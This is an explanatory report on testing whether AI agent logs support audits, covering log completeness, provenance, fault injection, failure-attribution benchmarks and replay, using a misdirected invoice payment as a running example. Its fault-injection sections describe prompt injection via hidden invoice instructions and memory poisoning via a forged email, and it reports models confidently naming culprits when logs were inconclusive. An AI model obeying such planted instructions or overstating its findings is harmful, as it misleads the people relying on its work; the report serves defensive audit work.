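Wang and colleagues suggest running the agent in a reference harness that records everything, then scoring the log under evaluation against that record. The buyer can add the extra recording to the code if the harness is open source. If the product is closed, the buyer can at least control the tools by connecting the agent to a dummy bank, mail server and purchasing system that each log every request. The test should include events the buyer can force, such as an invoice above the spending limit.

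A trial shows how complete the log is under test conditions. The agent may take a different path each time, so the buyer needs to repeat the trial. A short trial may also miss faults that appear only under heavy use, such as the harness dropping log entries.

Once the agent is in use, the company can compare the agent's log with separate records from the bank, the mail server, the purchasing system and the approval system. In the invoice case, these could confirm six actions: reading the invoice, checking the order, asking for approval, receiving it, paying and sending the email. All six have entries in the agent's log, so coverage would appear to be 1.

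Comparing the log with outside records fails here because the memory lookup leaves no such record. The blocked attempt doesn't leave one either if the harness enforces the spending limit itself. If the bank enforces the limit, it has a record of the refusal, and the comparison would show that the attempt is missing from the log. Outside records can prove that a log is incomplete, but a log that matches all of them may still have gaps.

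Investigators can sometimes recover part of what a log lacks. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides statistical signals in the text that agents generate, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote each part. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. But the method could not have recovered the manager's name or the blocked payment, because neither left a trace in the text.

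A log is more reliable if it records actions at a point they all have to pass through. Aegis does this for tool calls, and it records allowed, blocked and pending requests as separate states. A harness with this kind of checkpoint would have logged the blocked payment. In the Aegis paper's tests, the checkpoint added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is very little compared with the one to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. However, Aegis can't record actions that bypass it.

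### What common formats record by default

Agents' logs often follow OpenTelemetry's format. The project's conventions for generative AI specify which details software should record about each operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and under what names. In June 2026 the project moved these conventions into a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 21 August they were still marked as in development and the new repository had no official release. Because the conventions are still changing, a vendor that says it follows them should state which version.

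OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the text from before the move, assigns a requirement level to each detail. "Opt-in" means that the software omits the detail unless someone turns it on. Several of the details that the invoice investigation needs are opt-in or absent:

| Detail | Treatment in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Name of the tool | Recommended |
| Type of error | Required if the operation ended in an error |
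| Account number sent to the bank (a tool argument) | Opt-in |
| Supplier record that came back from memory (a tool result) | Opt-in |
| Text given to the model, including the invoice | Opt-in |
| The manager's approval | No standard operation for approvals, though developers may define one |

An entry logged with the default settings would show which tool ran and when, but not its inputs or result. The three thin entries in the invoice log contain about as much. If the harness logged all eight actions this way, coverage would be 1 but fidelity only 0.4.

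OpenTelemetry has these defaults because prompts and outputs are often large and may contain personal data, and the people who monitor a system should not always be able to read them. For live systems where volume or privacy is a concern, the conventions recommend storing this content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the log. However, they do not yet define a common method for recording these references and have only a to-do note in its place.

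Software that follows the conventions has the same gaps. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes in an example for OpenAI's models that developers must turn on the capture of prompts and responses. The AI company TinyFish points out that the conventions identify which agent ran, by name, ID and version, but not who authorised it to act or under what constraints. This information is more useful to a developer tracing a faulty version of the software than to an auditor trying to find out who approved a payment.

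Buyers can test whether a log follows the conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes using a tool called Weaver to check the records that a program emits. But a log can pass this check and still omit tool arguments, such as account numbers, because the conventions make them optional. A program that calculates coverage by looking for standard names could also count useful entries as missing if their fields have other names. Honeycomb, which sells a monitoring service, explains how customers can rename such fields.

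The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that MCP has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. Two products can therefore connect to the same payment system through MCP and keep very different logs. OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for recording MCP calls, but the developer has to adopt them.

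MCP's latest release as of September 2026, announced in July, lets companies centrally control which agents can use which systems. Duraphe calls this a real improvement. For the invoice agent, this would show that the agent was allowed to use the payment system, but not what it did there.

Some information never reaches the buyer's harness because the model's provider withholds it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but the provider may pass on only a summary, and the buyer can't recover the rest by turning on more logging. This limits what an investigator can learn about why the agent overlooked something. It doesn't lower record fidelity as Nian and colleagues define it, because an auditor can reconstruct a payment's effect without the reasoning behind it.

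### Whether ordinary monitoring tools are enough

Some people argue that agents need no special audit software because ordinary monitoring tools can do the job. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October that lets developers send agent traces to the monitoring tools they already use. Developers can also record more than OpenTelemetry's conventions include by default. The company in the invoice case could turn on recording of tool arguments and results, define an operation for approvals and add a field for the approver's name.

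Nian and colleagues reply that monitoring tools don't address responsibility or integrity. They cite a survey of 17 such tools, according to which records may miss links between steps. But they rated what that survey specifies, not what a customer could configure, so their rating doesn't rule out recording an approver's name in a monitoring tool. A well-configured monitoring tool could score 1 on every measure of completeness.

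Monitoring tools create another risk for audits because they often keep only a sample of traces. The conventions allow this, and they also let software shorten long messages. If a tool keeps a random tenth of traces, that may be enough to estimate how often an agent fails, but there is a 90 percent chance that the tool has not kept the trace of the particular payment an investigator needs. A buyer who relies on monitoring tools should therefore turn off sampling for runs that contain policy-relevant actions.

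## Testing whether a failure can be traced to its input

Suppose the company's log holds a full entry for every action, both in the run that made the payment and in the earlier run that changed the supplier record. To explain the loss, an investigator still has to connect the payment to that change and the change to the forged email. These connections are the payment's provenance. A buyer can test whether a log lets an investigator make them by planting errors with known origins and counting how many the investigator can trace to their origins from the log alone.

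### A graph of what depended on what

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance. PROV describes a history as a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as an email or a payment order. An activity is something that happens over a period, such as reading the email. An agent, in PROV's sense, is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, so the AI agent, the manager and the accounts department are all agents. An activity uses some entities and generates others, and one entity can derive from another.

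In the invoice case, the important chain runs backwards from the loss. Each arrow points to what the item before it used or came from:

$$\text{payment order} \to \text{payment} \to \text{supplier record} \to \text{memory edit} \to \text{forged email}$$

In their June 2026 survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues adapt PROV to AI agents. They leave out "came after" as a relation because order in time does not establish dependence. The manager's approval came just before the payment but did not supply the account number. A log sorted by time would still show the approval right next to the loss, with the email weeks away.

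The survey also labels each link by its origin. The software records some links during the run, an analyst or a model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares a few.

| Link | Origin |
|---|---|
| The payment step had the supplier record in its prompt | Recorded by the harness |
| The memory edit produced a new version of the supplier record | Recorded by the harness |
| The new account number came from the email | Inferred by comparing the two texts |
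| The payment would have gone elsewhere if the record had been correct | Inferred, or tested by rerunning with that input changed |
| "I used the bank details on file" | Declared by the agent |

Declared links are the weakest, since an agent's account of its own reasons can be wrong. Recorded links are reliable but too broad. The harness can record that the supplier record, the invoice and the purchase order were all in the prompt, but not which one determined the account number. So even with a perfect log, an investigator can only infer that the email caused the loss. Wang and colleagues recommend scoring recorded and inferred links separately, because inferred links are judgements that can't be checked against the log.

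Provenance is hardest to keep when information passes through memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, and defines a stored item's provenance as its source, timestamp and the transformation that produced it. According to Wang and colleagues, tools that track memory's influence mostly recover how the current run used an item, not the item's history. With such a tool, the investigator could trace the failure to the supplier record but no further back.

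### Planting faults

Fault injection means planting a known error in a run to see whether an investigator can find it from the log. A buyer testing the invoice agent might plant faults like these:

| Planted fault | Correct step | Correct input |
|---|---|---|
| A forged email changes a supplier's bank details | Memory edit in the earlier run | The email |
| The dummy purchasing system returns the wrong amount | Purchase-order check | The system's reply |
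| An invoice contains hidden instructions to pay twice | Reading the invoice | The hidden text |
| A summary of the agent's history omits a rule about approvals | Shortening the history | The summary |

The buyer writes down the correct answers before running anything, then runs the product with one fault at a time. Not every fault will cause a failure. The agent may notice that an email looks forged, for example, and then there is nothing to trace. So the buyer continues until it has, say, 40 runs in which the fault caused a failure and the same task succeeded without it. An agent that resists most faults will need more attempts, but that reflects its capability and should not affect its log's score. A buyer without access to the harness would need the vendor's help to plant the last fault in the table.

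Before handing over the logs, the buyer removes anything that gives the answer away. *When Agentic Executions Fail*, a 2026 study of faults in running agents, removed injection markers and revealing fields from its traces. It also hid the folder names, because the folders were sorted by type of fault. The buyer should also mix in logs from successful runs, because otherwise an investigator who blames some step in every log would look better than they are.

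The investigator must not have helped plant the faults and receives only the logs. For each log, they name the step and the input that caused the failure, report that nothing went wrong, or say that they can't tell from the log. A fault counts as traced only if both the step and the input are correct. The buyer should also report results for the step and the input separately, since an investigator may find the memory edit but not the email.

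If the buyer averages the time taken on solved cases only, a log that helps the investigator trace just the easy faults will produce a misleadingly short time. With a 60-minute limit, a better measure is the median over all 40 faults, counting each unsolved case as longer than 60 minutes. If the investigator solves fewer than half, the median is "more than 60 minutes".

Unsolved cases are also useful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording a logging defect for each question that investigators could not answer. The buyer can give the list of defects to the vendor.

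### More than one correct answer

Testers who plant a fault know where the error entered, but people can still disagree about which step to blame. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines that step as the earliest erroneous one whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the invoice case, that is probably the memory edit. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch the error but missed it, the blame falls on that component. In the invoice case, that would be the manager's approval if the manager's job included checking the account number.

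*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where a run first went wrong from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. It compares the two steps and counts only some mismatches as real disagreements.

The problem is greater when the buyer wants to score a whole graph. Wang and colleagues explain that one run often has several defensible graphs. Annotators may disagree about how finely to divide the steps, whether a document that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency, or whether an observation triggered a step that the agent had already planned. Scoring against a single official graph therefore partly measures whether the system's graph matches the annotators' habits.

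The survey offers three remedies without choosing between them. One is to list every graph that fits the run under stated conventions and accept any of them. *RecordRoute* (2026) does something similar for single steps by accepting any answer in a set of steps and actors. This is the simplest approach for a buyer, but the set must be narrow. If it includes the payment itself, an investigator can get full marks by pointing to the loss.

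Another remedy is to score each link separately and weight it by how many annotators included it. Suppose that three annotators all link the payment to the supplier record and to the approval, but only one links it to the purchase order. A log that supports the links to the record and the order, but not to the approval, recovers two of three links, or 67 percent. With weights, it scores

$$\frac{3 + 1}{3 + 3 + 1} \approx 57\%$$

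The weighted score is lower because the missing link is one that everyone agreed on.

The remaining option is to reduce every graph to a standard form, such as the smallest graph in which each link is necessary to explain the result. This removes arguments about redundant links but loses information. If both the supplier record and an old note in memory held the wrong account number, either alone would have misdirected the payment. Neither is therefore strictly necessary, and the reduced graph would show only one of the two causes.

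With any of these remedies, the survey recommends reporting how often annotators agreed, because their agreement limits how high a meaningful score can be. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes a related approach and scores a ranked list of possible causes rather than a single one, which suits an investigator who can check several.

### How much 40 faults can show

Suppose the investigator traces 28 of the 40 faults, or 70 percent. Another 40 faults of the same kinds would probably give a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If $\hat{p}$ is the share traced, $n$ the number of faults and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, the interval is

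$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 28 of 40, the interval runs from about 55 to 82 percent. A rival product that scored 32 of 40 would have an interval from about 65 to 90 percent, so this test alone would not show that its log is better. With 400 faults and the same 70 percent score, the interval would narrow to between 65 and 74 percent, but few buyers could afford 400 investigations.

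Planting the same faults in both products makes the comparison more sensitive, because the buyer can look only at the faults that the investigator traced in one product but not the other. Suppose the investigator could trace the same 28 faults from the rival's log, plus four more. If the products were equally good, all four differences would favour the same product one time in eight, so even this result would be weak evidence.

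The formula also assumes that the faults are independent. If the 40 faults are ten copies each of four types, and a log lacks the field needed to trace one type, the investigator will probably miss all ten faults of that type. The real uncertainty is then much wider than the interval. Varying the faults helps more than repeating them, and the buyer should report results by type.

### The 240-run experiment

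The most detailed test of log formats to date appeared in November 2026. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that many failures occur when the harness moves information between four places: the model's prompt, the history of the run, long-term memory and the outside world. They list eight such transfers:

- reading a tool's output
- assembling the prompt
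- compaction, which replaces older parts of the working text with a shorter summary
- writing to memory
- merging memories
- taking an action
- rolling back to an earlier state
- delegating work to another agent

Their harness writes a record of the inputs and outputs of each transfer. The record gives each piece of content an ID and a hash (a short code computed from the content), and labels how trustworthy and sensitive its source is. It also includes the approval for the transfer and the results of any checks. In the invoice case, the record of the memory edit would list the email as a source and label it untrusted. The records of the run that made the payment would list the same memory entry, so an investigator could follow the IDs from the payment back to the email.

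The authors tested this on 240 multi-step runs. Half were clean, and half contained planted faults, with 20 runs in each of six families:

- hidden instructions in something the agent reads, with a forged statement of their source
- a summary that drops a constraint set by the user
- merged memories that give a claim more authority than its source had
- reuse of an old approval after a rollback
- a rollback that leaves discarded information on the model's server
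- a helper agent that exceeds its permissions or passes on untrusted content

A program then searched the records of each faulty run for the step that caused the failure. For the transfer records, it followed the links backwards.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
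| Transfer records, with fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The program found the exact step in 13 of 120 runs when given the spans (OpenTelemetry's records of single operations), in 20 when given the tool log, and in 118 when given the full transfer records. The Wilson interval for 118 of 120 is 94 to 99.5 percent, so sampling error cannot explain the gap.

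The authors also removed parts of the full record to see which mattered most:

| Part removed | Exact step found |
|---|---|
| Links between pieces of content | 48.3% |
| Approvals and server-state identifiers | 65.0% |
| Comparisons of text before and after rewriting | 83.3% |

Removing the links caused the largest loss, 60 of the program's 118 correct answers. This is the clearest evidence that a log needs to record the links between its entries as well as the entries themselves.

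The experiment's main weakness is that the same two authors designed the faults, the record format and the program that read it. All six families of fault involve transfers that the format records in detail. A tool log has no entry for information left on a model's server, so the program could hardly have found that fault from one. None of the families is a plain reasoning error, such as a model misreading an account number on a genuine invoice. The experiment therefore shows that transfer records are enough to trace the failures they were designed to catch, but not how many real failures they would explain. The authors acknowledge that they have not yet tested the approach on live models in production.

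Links between content can also be too broad. If a prompt contains 40 emails and the harness lists everything in the prompt as a source of each memory edit, the list will include the forged email and 39 others. Two suggested fixes are to track the source of each claim or to summarise trusted and untrusted text separately.

Recording added little overhead. In 20,000 timed calls, seven of the eight types of transfer added a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds each. Compaction added 81.6 microseconds because the harness had to compare identifiers before and after. Ninety-nine percent of compactions took less than about 150 microseconds. The records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte.

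These figures leave out larger storage and time requirements. The records hold IDs and hashes, while the full emails, prompts and summaries are stored separately. For agents that work from screenshots, archiving the images could take hundreds of megabytes or more per thousand transfers. The times also cover only fixed checks, such as comparing identifiers. The harness needs an extra model call to detect that a reworded summary has lost a constraint, and that takes far longer. Such checks account for the difference between 91.7 and 98.3 percent, or eight runs.

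### The log or the investigator

A score of 70 percent depends on both the log and the person or model that read it. A skilled investigator may make a poor log look adequate, and a careless one may miss a cause that the log shows plainly. To separate the log's effect from the reader's, *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five AI models on the same runs while varying what the log contained.

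The runs resemble the invoice case. A component chooses a reference that is valid but wrong for the task. Later steps use it correctly, the system updates the wrong record, and a final check fails. Given the full log, the best models identified the step where the error began in 97.2 percent of 216 faulty runs and the worst in 33.8 percent, a gap due entirely to the model doing the investigating.

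When Zhu and Pu reduced the logs to fields with direct equivalents in OpenTelemetry, the models still detected almost every failure, but none found the origin in more than 0.5 percent of cases. In 99 percent of their answers, they named the later step where the damage appeared, which in the invoice case would be the payment. However, Zhu and Pu chose the fields conservatively, and a customised OpenTelemetry log could include more.

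They also removed one kind of information at a time, using 144 of the faulty runs:

| Log | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3% | 100% |
| Without tool inputs, outputs and changes of state | 81.2% | 100% |
| Without the links from references to records | 9.0% | 66.0% |
| Without the decision that chose the reference | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row result partly from the test's design. The runs come in pairs that differ only in where the fault entered. When the logs omit the decision, the two logs in a pair are identical, so an investigator who gives the same answer to both can be right about at most one. The models scored zero rather than half because they nearly always chose the later step that used the reference.

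Surprisingly, removing details of the tool calls (second row) left four of the five models at least as accurate as before and greatly helped the weakest. Extra detail can distract an investigator, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a longer log is easier to investigate. A company should still log tool calls, because an auditor needs them to establish what was paid.

Zhu and Pu also tested whether models abstain when a log is inconclusive. They used pairs of identical logs with different true origins, and told the models to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed logs, Claude Opus 5 still named a culprit 12.5 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.4 percent and GPT-5.5 87.5 percent, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. Asking the models to rule out alternatives first helped the first three but not the other two. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol abstain on more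 questions that it could have answered. A buyer who uses a model to investigate failures should therefore count confident wrong answers separately from abstentions.

The buyer can apply the same idea with the kind of reference log used to test completeness. Suppose that an investigator traces 36 of 40 faults from the reference log, and an equally skilled colleague traces 28 of the 40 from the vendor's log. Of the colleague's 12 failures, about eight are due to the vendor's log and the other four to the investigator's own limits. Neither person should see the same fault twice, because they would remember the answer. When comparing vendors, the buyer should use the same investigators for each and assign the faults to them at random.

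It also helps to know how often guessing would succeed. If 15 of the 40 faults enter through memory edits and each log contains only one such edit, someone who always blames the memory edit will name the correct step in 15 cases without reading anything else.

### What failure-attribution benchmarks add

Researchers have built benchmarks that score investigators on this task, usually called failure attribution. The best known is Who&When, from 2025. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes it as a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents that used GPT-4o, each labelled with the first decisive error. The best of its three original methods found the exact step where that error occurred in 14.2 percent of cases.

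Deng and colleagues appear to have the strongest result of 2026, reaching 52.7 percent in October. Their method has a model reconstruct a graph of which steps depended on which, then trace suspicious steps backwards and forwards through it. Without the graphs, the score fell to 36.4 percent. The links helped even though a model had to infer them, which supports Shah and Kathrotia's case for having the harness record them.

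Since the logs in Who&When did not change, the improvement from 14.2 to 52.7 percent comes from better investigators, apart from small differences in how the researchers ran the tests. A buyer can therefore compare one vendor's traceability score from 2025 with another's from 2026 only if the same investigator produced both. Newer or larger models aren't always better investigators. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently better when simply asked to find the error.

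How well an investigator can trace a failure still depends on what the log records. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 220 failed runs that included each component's inputs as well as its outputs. A model given the complete trace at once named the correct step in 28 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent when they removed the inputs and general information about the system. They also judged that at least 21 percent of the cases in Who&When, a benchmark that includes only outputs, are impossible to attribute reliably for that reason. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) found that the final answer alone was enough for a complete diagnosis in only 14 of 216 failed runs.

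TRAIL, also from 2025, contains 143 traces of research and software tasks in which people marked the errors by hand. Early models did poorly on it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that a GPT-4o judge never picked the exact step, while always guessing the same position was right in 10 percent of the research traces and 3 percent of the software traces. The judge saw only each step's name, status and attributes, so its failure may be partly due to the log.

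By October 2026, a tool called Sauron, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had beaten the best earlier method tested on TRAIL's research traces. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) reports that Sauron's accuracy was 18 percentage points higher for an error's location and 19 points higher for location and type together, at two to three times the cost of the alternatives. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines TRAIL's accuracy measures as the share of reported errors that match a marked error, so a tool that reports only one obvious error per trace could score very well.

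In most benchmarks, annotators read a failed run and judge which correction would have saved it, without trying the correction. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), they also saw suggestions from three models first, which may have influenced them. Human annotators agree only moderately with each other. Before discussing their differences, Chen and colleagues' experts reached an agreement score of 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. AgenTracer instead plants faults and reruns failed tasks with changes, so its labels rest on what happened when something changed, much like the answers in a buyer's own test. It then uses the results to train a model to find errors.

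Planted faults seem to be easier to find than natural ones. Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When, contains about 12,000 failed runs with planted errors. Deng and colleagues' method found 80.3 percent of the errors on 300 of its text runs, against 52.7 percent on the original benchmark. Zhu and Pu's five models found between 33.8 and 97.2 percent of planted faults, but only 9.6 to 24.3 percent of the errors in Chen and colleagues' natural failures. These sets of runs also differ in other ways, such as length. Even so, a buyer should use a fault-injection score to compare logs, not to predict what share of real incidents investigators will be able to explain.

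Failures are much harder to trace in long runs. On the longest runs in Who&When, with 33 to 130 steps, Deng and colleagues scored only 17.2 percent. Many agents now work for longer than that. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the median run ranges from 51 to 257.5 steps depending on the source, and the root cause typically lies 24 to 186 steps before the end. A test of short invoice payments would therefore overstate how well a log supports investigations of long projects. It would also miss the forged email unless the buyer included the earlier run.

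### Tracing the claims in a report

For agents that mainly write reports, the failure to be traced is a false statement. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose four measures for agents that search for sources and write up the results. They build a graph that links each claim to the reasoning behind it, and that reasoning to its sources. Each link shows whether a source supports or contradicts a claim.

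Suppose a company asks an agent to report on a supplier's finances. The report makes ten claims and contains 12 citations.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to sources | 8 of 10, or 0.80 |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough | 9 of 12, or 0.75 |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions | 1 of 2, or 0.50 |
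| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim | 4 minutes |

Coverage can be high while soundness is low, because a claim may be traceable to a real document that doesn't support it. Rasheed and colleagues cite research that found citation accuracies of only 40 to 80 percent across such systems. Coverage and soundness are also easy to confuse. In their own example, Rasheed and colleagues explain a soundness score of 0.25 by counting traceable claims, although the formula counts citations.

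Each measure has a weakness that another can partly offset. An agent could raise soundness from 0.75 to 1 by deleting its three unsupported citations, but coverage would fall if any claim lost its only source. Contradiction transparency requires someone to find all the conflicts independently, and it is undefined when there are none. Audit effort depends on the expert. The paper suggests estimating it from the number of steps and sources in each path, though a short path to the wrong document would then look easy to audit.

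The paper responds to the objection that ordinary logs already provide enough traceability by pointing out that a log shows which documents an agent opened but not which passage supports which claim. It also rejects the idea that better models will remove the need to link claims to passages, since a reader has to check even a correct claim. Both replies are reasonable, but the paper is a proposal and does not show that readers make fewer mistakes when they use agents with higher scores.

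NIST is developing tools that automate part of this checking. Its *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* (May 2026) describes language-model judges that compare each citation with documents chosen by people. The faithfulness probe checks whether the source supports the claim, the completeness probe (unrelated to log completeness) checks for cherry-picking, and the sufficiency probe checks whether the source is strong enough for the claim. The system stores each verdict and a written reason for it in an audit trail alongside the report. The probes can run while the agent works or afterwards.

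Because the judges are language models, a buyer should have people recheck a sample of the verdicts. The probes can show that a document supports a claim, but not that the agent relied on the document when writing. Their results also depend on the documents being accurate. If the invoice agent reported that a supplier had changed its bank account and cited the supplier record, the claim would pass the faithfulness probe because the record contains the new number, even if the agent had entered it. To prevent this, the company would have to exclude from the trusted collection any records the agent can edit.

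## Testing whether a run can be replayed

An investigator who has traced the misdirected payment to the supplier record still can't be sure a correct record would have prevented the loss. To find out, someone has to run the agent again with a correct record. Many vendors say their products can "replay" a run, but they use the word for four different things, only one of which is this test.

### Four meanings of replay

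The simplest form of replay is viewing, or stepping through the stored log on a screen. In a recorded rerun, the harness runs again but receives the saved responses of the model and the tools. In a live rerun, the harness starts from the same saved state and the model generates new responses. A changed rerun is a live rerun with one input changed, to test whether that input caused the failure.

The names of replay features can be misleading. *NovaFabric* lists five replay modes, and three of them execute nothing. Its "exact" mode, for example, reports whether a run would qualify for exact repetition. Its "mocked" mode is a recorded rerun. Its experimental "intervention" mode lets a user substitute a model response and see what the agent does next. However, a substituted tool result changes only the output file and never reaches the agent. In the invoice case, the supplier record was a tool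 result, so this mode could not test whether the record caused the loss.

The four meanings can form a scale, because each level needs everything the previous one needs and something more:

| Level | What runs again | Evidence that earns the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Viewing | Nothing | Someone who never saw the run can step through every action, with its inputs and result |
| 2. Recorded rerun | The harness | With the network disconnected, the harness makes the same requests in the same order and reaches the same end state |
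| 3. Live rerun | The harness and the model | In at least 20 repeats, the failure recurs about as often as it did in the original task |
| 4. Changed rerun | The harness and the model, from the point of the change | The buyer picks the input to change, and the vendor runs the changed and unchanged versions at least 20 times each |

Viewing and a recorded rerun can look identical on a screen. To tell them apart, the buyer can alter one saved response, such as the amount on the purchase order. A viewer will show the later steps unchanged. In a rerun, the harness will put the altered amount into its next prompt. That prompt will no longer match the saved one, so the replay should stop with an error.

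*PACE* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, has a similarly strict rule that a replay succeeds only if every field that should be deterministic matches. The replay uses saved model responses, and any run that calls the model again counts separately as a "non-deterministic replication". A vendor who claims that replay "works" should say whether it means replaying with saved responses or calling the model again.

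### What the vendor has to save

| Item | Needed from | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts and model responses | Viewing | The text of the invoice and the order to pay |
| Tool responses and approvals | Viewing | The supplier record, the blocked payment, the manager's reply |
| Harness code, settings and order of events | Recorded rerun | The version of the harness that ran that day |
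| Model version | Live rerun | The exact version, as well as the product name |
| Sampling settings | Live rerun | How the software chose among possible next words |
| Memory state | Live rerun | Everything in memory that day, including other suppliers |
| Environment snapshot | Live rerun | The open purchase orders and the spending limit |
| Server cache state | Live rerun | The ID of the session on the model's server |

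A recorded rerun needs less saved data than a live one because it repeats only queries whose results were saved. In a live rerun, the model might search the memory for a supplier under a different name, and the saved result from the original search would be useless. A live rerun therefore needs a copy of the whole memory as it stood at the time of the original run.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions that guarantee a faithful replay of a recorded run. The task, code and settings must stay fixed. The harness must behave the same way when given the same inputs. The record must include every response or scheduling decision that affected the run. The replay must check each request against the record before returning the saved response. The guarantee holds no matter how unpredictable the model and outside services are, because the replay never contacts them. It does not cover timing,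 so a failure caused by a slow network might not reappear.

Common log formats can hold what a recorded rerun needs from each model call. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compares several existing trace formats and finds that none keeps enough to resend an agent's requests word for word. The paper's own traces, which cover 10,056 sessions and 241,674 model calls, do keep enough. They use OpenTelemetry's format and include the full messages. A vendor can therefore reach this level without inventing a format, but it has to store the content that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

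The cache is the item vendors are most likely to miss. A model's server keeps intermediate calculations for text it has already processed, to avoid repeating them. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) in which an agent abandoned a line of work and rolled back. Calculations from the abandoned work stayed in the cache and changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request did not contain the discarded text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. An investigator who sent the saved prompt to a fresh session would get the correct decision and might conclude the failure had been a fluke. Shah and Kathrotia expect this mainly in sessions that keep their state on the server after a rollback. They recommend logging the cache and session IDs, or noting that the provider does not reveal them.

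### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Even a complete record does not guarantee that a live rerun will repeat the original. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. A buyer can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to 0, so the software always takes the highest-scoring token. In theory, the same prompt should then always produce the same text.

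Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee that a model will give the same output each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which an open-weight model was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

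The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A model's server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and affects how the server splits up its sums. The scores the model gives to possible next tokens therefore vary slightly with other customers' traffic. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the model picks, and it then generates every later token from different text.

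Thinking Machines Lab showed that answers differed between runs mainly because the batch size changed. The usual explanation had been that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but the same multiplication gave the same result every time when the batch stayed the same. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses. The effect is strongest in models that write out long reasoning, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows.

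Exact repetition is possible but slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a small model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a widely used serving program adopted the approach. *CoRun* (2026) measured server throughput losses of up to 74 percent. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed exact repetition, the throughput for all 11 fell by 56 percent. Both papers propose methods that reduce the slowdown. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is an engineering tradeoff, not a fundamental limit. But only whoever runs the server can choose to make that tradeoff, and an agent vendor that rents a model from a provider usually can't.

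Runs also vary for reasons other than arithmetic. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the sources of variation by where they enter a run, from the choice of tokens to the tools and the outside world. A fixed random seed controls only the choice of tokens, so a replay can still differ if a supplier's website or a database row has changed since the original run.

The model itself may also have changed, because a provider can update a model without changing its name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes an auditing tool that records both the model name it requested and the name the provider returned. This catches a substitution only if the provider reports it. Once the provider retires a model, anyone who relied on the provider's servers can no longer do a live rerun.

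### Scoring a live rerun as a rate

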